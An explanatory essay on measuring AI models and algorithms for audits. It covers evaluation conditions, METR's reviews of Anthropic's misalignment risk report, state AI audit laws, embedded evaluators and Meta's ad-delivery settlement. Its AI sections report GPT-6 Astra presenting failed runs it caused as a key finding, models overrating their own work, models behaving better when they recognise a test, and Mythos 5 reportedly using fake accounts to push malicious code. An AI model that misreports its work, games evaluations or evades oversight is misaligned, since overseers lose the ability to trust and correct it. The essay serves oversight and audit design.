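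The score is the share of items a model meets on a list of what Epoch would expect from an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe the first round of the test, held in October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They explain that a task with a score of 65% is still a failed task, and that they would have rejected or revised every piece of work in that round if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier items on the list and missed the harder ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their word limits so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. None of the six models tested in November met the employee standard on any task drawn from Epoch's work.

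One likely reason for the gap is that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. In the October round, models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work requiring judgement. Companies may also train their models for the kinds of questions used in benchmarks. Using a model to grade the work would have been unreliable, because the models tended to rate their own output above better human work.

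The tie on the index was also imprecise, as two models with the same score can still differ noticeably in ability. Epoch AI's published 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's index score ran from about 159 to 166. The best models have been gaining about 14 points a year, so that range covers roughly six months of progress.

The 17-point gap is uncertain. The October round had only 11 tasks. If the November round had a similar number, and the gap between the two models typically varied by 20 points from task to task, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4 to 30 points. The choice of jobs also matters. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, so Epoch's result doesn't prove that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general. But the result does show that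 an auditor who set a safety threshold on the index would treat the two models alike, even if one was much better at the work that worried the auditor.

### How test conditions change the score

A model's score also depends on how much effort the tester puts into getting good results. Better instructions, extra attempts and better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in several steps) all help. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A tester who allowed only one attempt would therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with the model by trying repeatedly.

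Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. When the Remote Labor Index first appeared, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects. Fable 5 later completed 15.8%, but the Center for AI Safety had paired the newer models with stronger scaffolding. Running an older model with the new scaffolding would show how much of the increase came from the models and how much from the scaffolding. In a safety audit, weak testing is the more dangerous mistake because it makes a model look less capable than it is.

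Testers also have to decide which protections to leave on. AISI tested Mythos 5 with internet access and without the safeguards used in Anthropic's general releases. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, using generic software and leaving out protections that its products normally have. Astra misbehaved less than the other models tested, and even less with the protections on. Removing protections makes models easier to compare, but to learn how safe a product is for its users, an auditor has to test it with its protections on.

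Whether a model recognises a test is harder to control, and a model that does may behave better than it would in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test runs, but recognises the test in 60% of runs and always behaves well in those. Its misbehaviour rate in the remaining runs is 2% ÷ 0.4, or 5%. If it recognises the test in 95% of runs, the same 2% implies a rate of 40% in the rest. An auditor who can't estimate how often the model recognises the test can't tell these cases apart, and more runs of the same test won't help.

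This uncertainty has already caused disagreement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found newer models better behaved than Mythos 5, but disagreed about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being evaluated. Training can cause a similar problem even without such awareness. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to tell whether a company has made its model safer or merely taught it to do well on safety benchmarks. In her view, no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control.

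### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Because there is no settled method, an auditor has to weigh different kinds of evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this in October 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic had rated this risk low for the period up to mid-July, up from "very low" in February.

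Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. They can be grouped by the kind of evidence they need.

| Evidence needed | Anthropic's claims |
|---|---|
| Capability | The models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly |
| Propensity | Known misalignment would do little expected harm; severe misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely if it affects all of a model's behaviour, and would do little expected harm if it appears only in certain contexts |
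| Safeguards | Protections would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, and are somewhat likely to prevent one from misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive |
| Completeness of the analysis | Anthropic has considered the important threats, and the risk that someone deliberately builds in misalignment is low |

No single metric can establish a claim such as "very unlikely". To argue that the models have no severe and pervasive misalignment, Anthropic drew on experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately trained models badly, a study of how it had trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour. The report also lists reasons the rating could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

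Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They based it on the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

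They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. An invented example shows how a conclusion can depend mostly on one part of the evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims, a 1% chance that a model with such aims could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.05%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 2.5%, even though the evidence about its aims and the safeguards is no worse.

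A conclusion that rests on limited capability therefore needs frequent review. The capability tests are also becoming less informative. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary that shares its name with the report it discusses, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning that models score so high that the tests can no longer show how much better a new model is.

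METR's other reviews show why an auditor should assess a conclusion separately from the evidence for it. Anthropic claimed in its February report that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It was more confident in this because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An auditor reviewing a model before its release will not have that evidence.

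The most recent of these, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was written with access to extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A threshold therefore doesn't determine the result of an audit if experts can disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

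METR also questions the usual practice of assessing a single model at its public release. Developers use models internally, including some they never release, and according to Anthropic's report, this internal use is the more likely source of a catastrophe from misalignment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. METR (2026) later concluded that periodically assessing a company was a much more promising way to measure risks from misalignment.

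### What state laws ask auditors to check

The governor of Illinois signed the state's audit law in July 2026. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that it was modelled on similar bills in California and New York. The audits start in 2028 and cover developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Each developer has to publish a framework that sets out how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect its systems from attack and govern itself, and the auditor checks whether the developer follows it.

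The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises the Illinois law and related measures in California and Virginia, and mentions no required metric or threshold in any of them. The group advocates for such laws and helped with the Illinois and California bills.

| State | What the law does | Who would choose the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Requires a yearly independent audit | Largely the developer, through its framework |
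| California | Sets up working groups on audit standards and a register of AI auditors | The working groups could recommend some |
| Virginia | Orders a study of how to license auditors | Not yet decided |

Under the Illinois approach, an auditor can easily check whether a company ran the tests it promised and kept the results. It is much harder to judge a promise to add protections once a model gives "significant" help to someone planning an attack. If the framework doesn't define "significant", the auditor has to interpret it. If it does, the company has chosen the threshold, and an auditor who checks only compliance could approve it for following a weak framework.

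Finding people to do the audits is also a problem. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, says the law describes "a profession that does not exist". The Transparency Coalition compares the new auditors to the large accounting firms, but accountants work to established standards. It says the only generally recognised framework for AI risk is a voluntary one that NIST published in 2023.

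Leaving the metric open is probably right for now, because models could saturate a benchmark written into law in 2026 before the first Illinois audits begin. California's working groups could still require auditors to publish the details needed to interpret a score: the exact formula, how many attempts the model had, which tools and protections were on, and how often the model appeared to detect that it was being tested.

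## How auditors and public authorities can measure together

A regulator can order a company to hand over data but may have few people who can analyse it, while an outside auditor often has the skills but no power to demand the data. The table compares four arrangements meant to combine the regulator's powers with the auditor's skills.

| Arrangement | Who picks the metric | Who holds the data | Who pays | Who may publish |
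|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court settlement over Meta's housing adverts | The US Justice Department and Meta, by negotiation | Meta, which gives a reviewer totals for each advert | Meta | The Justice Department |
| Campaign group's tests of Facebook job adverts | The group | The group, but only for its own tests | The group | The group |
| Inspection by a regulator or state audit office | The authority | The company or public body, which has to hand it over | Taxpayers | The authority, within confidentiality rules |
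| Evaluators working inside an AI company | The evaluator, sometimes within a scope agreed with the company | The company | Varies | The evaluator, after any redactions by the company |

### A negotiated metric for housing adverts

In June 2022 the Justice Department accused Meta of breaking the Fair Housing Act by using algorithms that relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to decide which Facebook users saw housing adverts. Meta denied wrongdoing, and a court approved a settlement six days after the accusation. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, Meta paid $115,054, the largest penalty the Act then allowed, and agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System" to make the audiences for these adverts more balanced.

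The metric compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has recently seen an advert on Meta's platforms. The actual audience is the part of that group that saw this particular advert. For each audience, Meta works out every group's share of impressions, where one impression is one showing of an advert to one person. The distance between the two, which the settlement calls the variance, is

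variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

with the sum taken over the groups. It is a form of "earth mover's distance", and it gives the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the two audiences to match. Suppose the eligible audience is 60% White, 15% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% other, and the advert's impressions are 50% White, 25% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% other. Two of the shares differ by 10 points, so the variance is ½ × 20, or 10%.

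The parties took another six months to agree how small the variance had to be. They set targets for "coverage", the share of housing adverts whose variance is at most 10% or at most 5%. The targets rose in August and December 2023, then stayed the same until the settlement ended. The table shows the first and last targets for adverts with at least 300 impressions, and the earliest and latest results from two reports by the independent reviewer, Guidehouse, both titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023 and 2024).

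| Variance | Target, April 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met all of these targets and a parallel set for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions. Its first results already exceeded six of the eight targets for August 2023, so the early targets were not very demanding.

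### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Guidehouse recalculated the coverage from totals that Meta supplied for each advert, and its figures matched Meta's to the decimal. This confirmed Meta's arithmetic but not its counts of impressions, because Guidehouse had no records of individual users and ran no adverts itself. The Justice Department had said that Meta must provide any information needed to verify compliance, with the court settling disputes, so the check was weak partly because of how the parties defined verification.

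Meta estimates users' race from surname and postcode, and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy. Guidehouse's most useful work tested the effect of this noise on artificial data. Without the noise, 54.2% of adverts had a variance of at most 5%, but with it, only 32.9% did on average. The noise usually makes Meta's results look worse, because if two audiences match exactly, any random error makes them look different.

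The other choice was the minimum probability at which the method assigns someone a race. Meta uses 50%. When Guidehouse raised this to 60%, again without noise, the share of adverts within the 5% limit fell from 54.2% to 12.9%. Guidehouse considered 50% normal practice, and real results may be less sensitive because nearly a third of the artificial adverts were within a percentage point of the limit. Still, changing this threshold moved the result by 41 points, while the target for that measure rose by about 8 points over the whole of 2023.

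### Testing the settlement from outside

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) found three ways Meta could meet the targets without giving more people a fair chance of seeing an advert.

The first is to show the advert to the same people repeatedly. If Meta shows an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women each get half of the impressions. If the eligible audience is also evenly split, the variance is zero.

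The second is to concentrate on small adverts, since an advert with 1,000 impressions counts as much towards coverage as one with a million. Imana and colleagues calculated the possible effect using a sample of about 33,000 political adverts from 2024. The race target lets Meta leave out 19% of adverts at the 10% limit, and if those were the largest, 78.9% of all impressions would not be subject to the limit. The calculation is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that Meta chose adverts this way, but Guidehouse's coverage figures could not have shown it if Meta had.

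The third is levelling down, which means reducing one group's access without improving another's. If an advert reaches 600 men and 400 women, Meta could equalise the numbers by showing it to 200 fewer men.

*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) adds that the goal should not depend on how a platform delivered adverts in the past. The settlement's baseline does, because it gives more weight to eligible users who saw more adverts over the previous 30 days. If equal numbers of men and women fit an advertiser's targeting but men saw 60% of those earlier adverts, delivering 60% of the new advert's impressions to men would produce a variance of zero. The weighting makes some sense, since frequent users have more chances to see any advert, but it carries earlier bias into the standard for judging later adverts.

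To test the system itself, Imana and colleagues bought adverts for products such as hair care, golf and university courses. They ran each advert twice, once labelled as housing, which turns the system on, and once without the label. They did this 36 times, with a budget of $20 per advert. In all 18 race tests, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, falling below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex was mostly small even without the system.

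Outsiders can't see the eligible audience, so the researchers estimated it from the average audience of the adverts with the system on. This estimate partly assumes what they wanted to test. The results are good evidence that the system gives very different adverts similar audiences, but they can't confirm that those audiences are the right ones.

With Meta's balancing system on, the average advert reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. In four of six comparisons for the hair-care advert, both groups saw less of it. The researchers also tried splitting an advert's budget instead, which reached more people in every group and cost less than Meta's system. The loss therefore resulted from Meta's design, and a metric that included the number of people reached would have given Meta a reason to avoid it.

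Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts. The tests suggest that will alone has a limited effect, although a civil rights lawyer told ProPublica that the settlement showed bias in algorithms had "never been a question of feasibility" but one of will. Black users received 43–44% of the hair-care advert's impressions when it had a housing label, 55–60% with a job or credit label, and 60–65% with no label. This was only one advert, run three times for each label, but the difference is what one would expect if Meta worked hardest on housing adverts, where it had agreed to a target and a reviewer.

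The settlement expired on 27 June 2026, so Meta no longer has to meet the coverage targets or provide reports every four months. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviewer's reports, the last covering the period through August 2024. The page therefore doesn't show whether Meta met the targets in the final 22 months. A renewal under the same legal theory also looks unlikely because the federal government has retreated from disparate-impact cases since 2025.

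### Outside evidence on job adverts

In Europe, the authorities became involved after the campaign group Global Witness tested who saw job adverts on Facebook when the advertiser had not targeted either sex. Napolitano reports that in France, women made up 93% of the audience for preschool teaching jobs and 6% of the audience for mechanics' jobs.

Either figure alone would be hard to interpret without knowing how many women were eligible to see the advert. Comparing the two gives much stronger evidence, because the share of women on Facebook can't explain an 87-point gap between adverts with neutral targeting. If half the eligible audience were women, the variance under the American formula would be 43% for the teaching advert and 44% for the mechanics' advert, both more than four times the settlement's looser limit.

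Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights foundation Clara Wichmann took evidence of this kind to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. On 18 February 2025 the Institute found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job adverts to Dutch users (MediaLaws, *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). The Institute considered that Meta should have monitored its algorithm and adjusted it to prevent this (see Dotto (2025), *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion in October 2025.

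Meta rejected the French decision. It had argued that its algorithms were simply designed to reach the people most interested in an advert, just as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine. The argument has some force, since an advert that nobody clicks on helps neither employers nor job seekers. But these advertisers hadn't asked for an audience of mostly one sex, whereas a sports brand chooses its magazine. Readers can also buy a different magazine, but a woman who never sees an advert for a mechanic's job on Facebook has no way of knowing that the job was advertised.

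*Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides on the California Assembly's website, suggests a way to handle such a defence. When outcomes differ greatly between groups, the parties negotiate over whether a valid factor explains the difference. If they accept one, the auditor measures again, adjusting for it. Meta's factor would be predicted interest. But a platform learns what interests people partly from what it has shown them, so adjusting for predicted interest could remove the disparity that the auditor is looking for. An authority should accept the factor only if the company can show that it doesn't simply reproduce past delivery.

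This arrangement left Global Witness completely free to choose its tests and publish the results. But a group that can see only its own adverts can't tell how skewed the average job advert is. The finding that Meta should have adjusted its algorithm also doesn't specify how balanced an audience has to be. The European decisions identified the harm but gave later auditors no number to check. The American settlement had a precise number, but with serious gaps in it.

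### Public technical units and state auditors

Authorities can avoid relying on volunteers by hiring their own technical staff. In 2020, France created PEReN, a government team of data scientists that works for ministries and regulators. The European Commission opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in 2023 to help enforce the Digital Services Act. Sharing a unit makes sense because one regulator may need to analyze an algorithm in detail only occasionally, and few regulators can compete with technology companies for specialists. However, much of the work supports investigations, so outsiders may wait a long time to see the method.

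Cooperation is looser in the UK, where the competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Its 2022 discussion paper, *Auditing algorithms*, says that an audit without commonly agreed standards can offer only advice, not assurance. It suggests that regulators could help develop those standards, approve auditors, secure access for them and act on the auditors' findings. It also proposes a secure way for academics, campaign groups and the public to pass evidence to regulators. This could save a lot of time, since Global Witness had to bring formal complaints country by country.

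A public authority can use its own powers to inspect an algorithm. In the paper's example, Australia's competition commission inspected the ranking algorithm of the hotel comparison site Trivago and found that it favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. An outsider could have noticed that the top hotel was often not the cheapest, but showing that commission affected the ranking is much easier with access to the algorithm.

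State audit offices, which check government spending and performance, already have legal access to public bodies' records. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK have written a shared guide, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, with questions for each stage of a project. It lets auditors in different countries ask about the same things, though each still has to choose a threshold. These offices mostly audit the public sector, so they could examine a benefits algorithm but generally not Facebook.

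Capacity is the main limit on all of these bodies. Raji and colleagues found that public inspections in other industries tend to begin with a complaint or a sign of high risk, because inspectors can't visit everyone. Authorities will probably have to do the same with algorithms, so outside tests are valuable for deciding what to inspect.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In the newest arrangement, independent evaluators work inside the companies that build general-purpose models. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

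| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Veto over reports | None | Assessors publish independently |
| Redactions | Narrow ones | Confidential information |
| Delays | None announced | OpenAI can request them |

Anthropic's terms look somewhat better for publication, although its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Even a narrow redaction can matter a great deal. METR, for example, lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the public never saw. Delay can matter too because a warning about a model helps less once the model is in use.

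Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but METR is less independent because it is there at Anthropic's invitation. A bank examiner works for a public authority, and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave. An evaluator who values access to a company may soften a finding without being asked, especially after months of working alongside friendly and well-informed staff. Economists call this capture, and it can happen without bad faith.

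A law could let auditors in without an invitation. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that California lawmakers want independent safety auditors stationed inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Whether this reduces capture will depend on who chooses the auditors, who pays them and how long they stay. If companies can choose and replace their auditors, as platforms can under the Digital Services Act, the auditors will still have reason to be lenient. A public authority could appoint the auditors, rotate them every few years and receive the full text of any report the company redacts.

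### A joint procedure

*Algorithm Audits* presents the Meta settlement as a three-step model: identify the harm, define the metric and set targets. Those steps are sound, but the settlement shows that they aren't enough, and a fuller procedure would have six steps.

1. Agree what claim the audit will test.
2. Fix the metric and the threshold.
3. Pilot them.
4. Publish the results in a common format.
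5. Enter every audit in a public register.
6. Review the metric on a set date.

The complaint against Meta alleged discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin. The metric covered only sex and race, and measured them separately, so it could miss a disparity that affected only Black women. Writing down the claim being tested as "Meta's system gives men and women a similar chance of seeing a housing advert" would have made the gaps obvious, including the difference between counting impressions and counting people. A written claim also makes it harder to present a result as showing more than it does. Raji and colleagues describe how the face recognition company Clearview AI used a civil liberties group's method to claim that it was "100% accurate" across demographic groups. This did not address the legal objections to how the company had collected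 its photographs.

The company should explain what data exist, and the outside auditor should propose ways to measure the claim, but the authority should decide the threshold and publish its reasons. The settlement rightly fixed its targets in advance. A similar agreement should also fix the technical settings, such as how race is estimated, and require tests of how changing them affects the results.

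The parties should pilot the metric before agreeing targets, starting with invented cases whose right answer they already know. The example of 100 men and one woman takes a minute to calculate, and the settlement's metric would have failed it. A pilot with real adverts could then have measured reach and cost, and shown that Meta's first design made adverts reach fewer people. Guidehouse examined the metric with artificial data, but its first report came out almost six months after the parties had agreed the targets.

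Guidehouse published the same tables in each report, so anyone can compare 2023 with 2024. A common format should also give the number of cases, what the auditor left out, who paid for the audit and where the company made redactions. Imana and colleagues recommend reporting separate results for small and large advertising campaigns, which would expose a platform that balanced only the small ones.

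New York's hiring law has no public register of audits, so researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for them. The Justice Department's case page served as a register for one company, but such a page can go out of date once people stop paying attention to the case. An authority should keep a permanent list that includes overdue and inconclusive audits, so that readers don't see only the successes.

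By August 2024, Meta exceeded each of the final targets by 3 to 8 points, and in 2025 outside researchers published criticisms of the metric, but the December 2023 targets remained in force for another year. A yearly review could have raised the targets or changed the metric to count people instead of impressions. Outsiders should be able to submit evidence to the review, since they found most of the problems in this case.

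### Objections to joint measurement

One objection is that negotiating with the company compromises the audit. The company knows its system far better than the authority does, and both sides want an agreement they can call a success. Raji and colleagues argue that auditors need to be chosen and paid independently. An authority could meet that condition by selecting the auditor itself and charging the company a fee. The authority must also let outsiders run their own tests, because the parties to an agreement are unlikely to look for its flaws.

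Cost is a fair concern for small companies, and the DRCF says any new audit requirement should be proportionate. But some of the most informative tests were cheap. Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of adverts at $20 an advert, for a total advertising budget of $1,440, though the researchers' time would have cost far more. An authority could use tests like these to screen many systems and save full inspections for the ones that do badly.

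Companies also worry about trade secrets. For each housing advert, Guidehouse received a scrambled identifier, the dates, the impressions by group and the variance. None of this reveals how Meta's algorithm ranks adverts, and adding the number of people reached wouldn't either. Secrecy is easier to justify when evaluators work inside an AI company, where a detailed account of how a safeguard failed could help an attacker. The company can then leave the details out of the public report, but the authority should see them, and the report should list the conclusions that depend on them.
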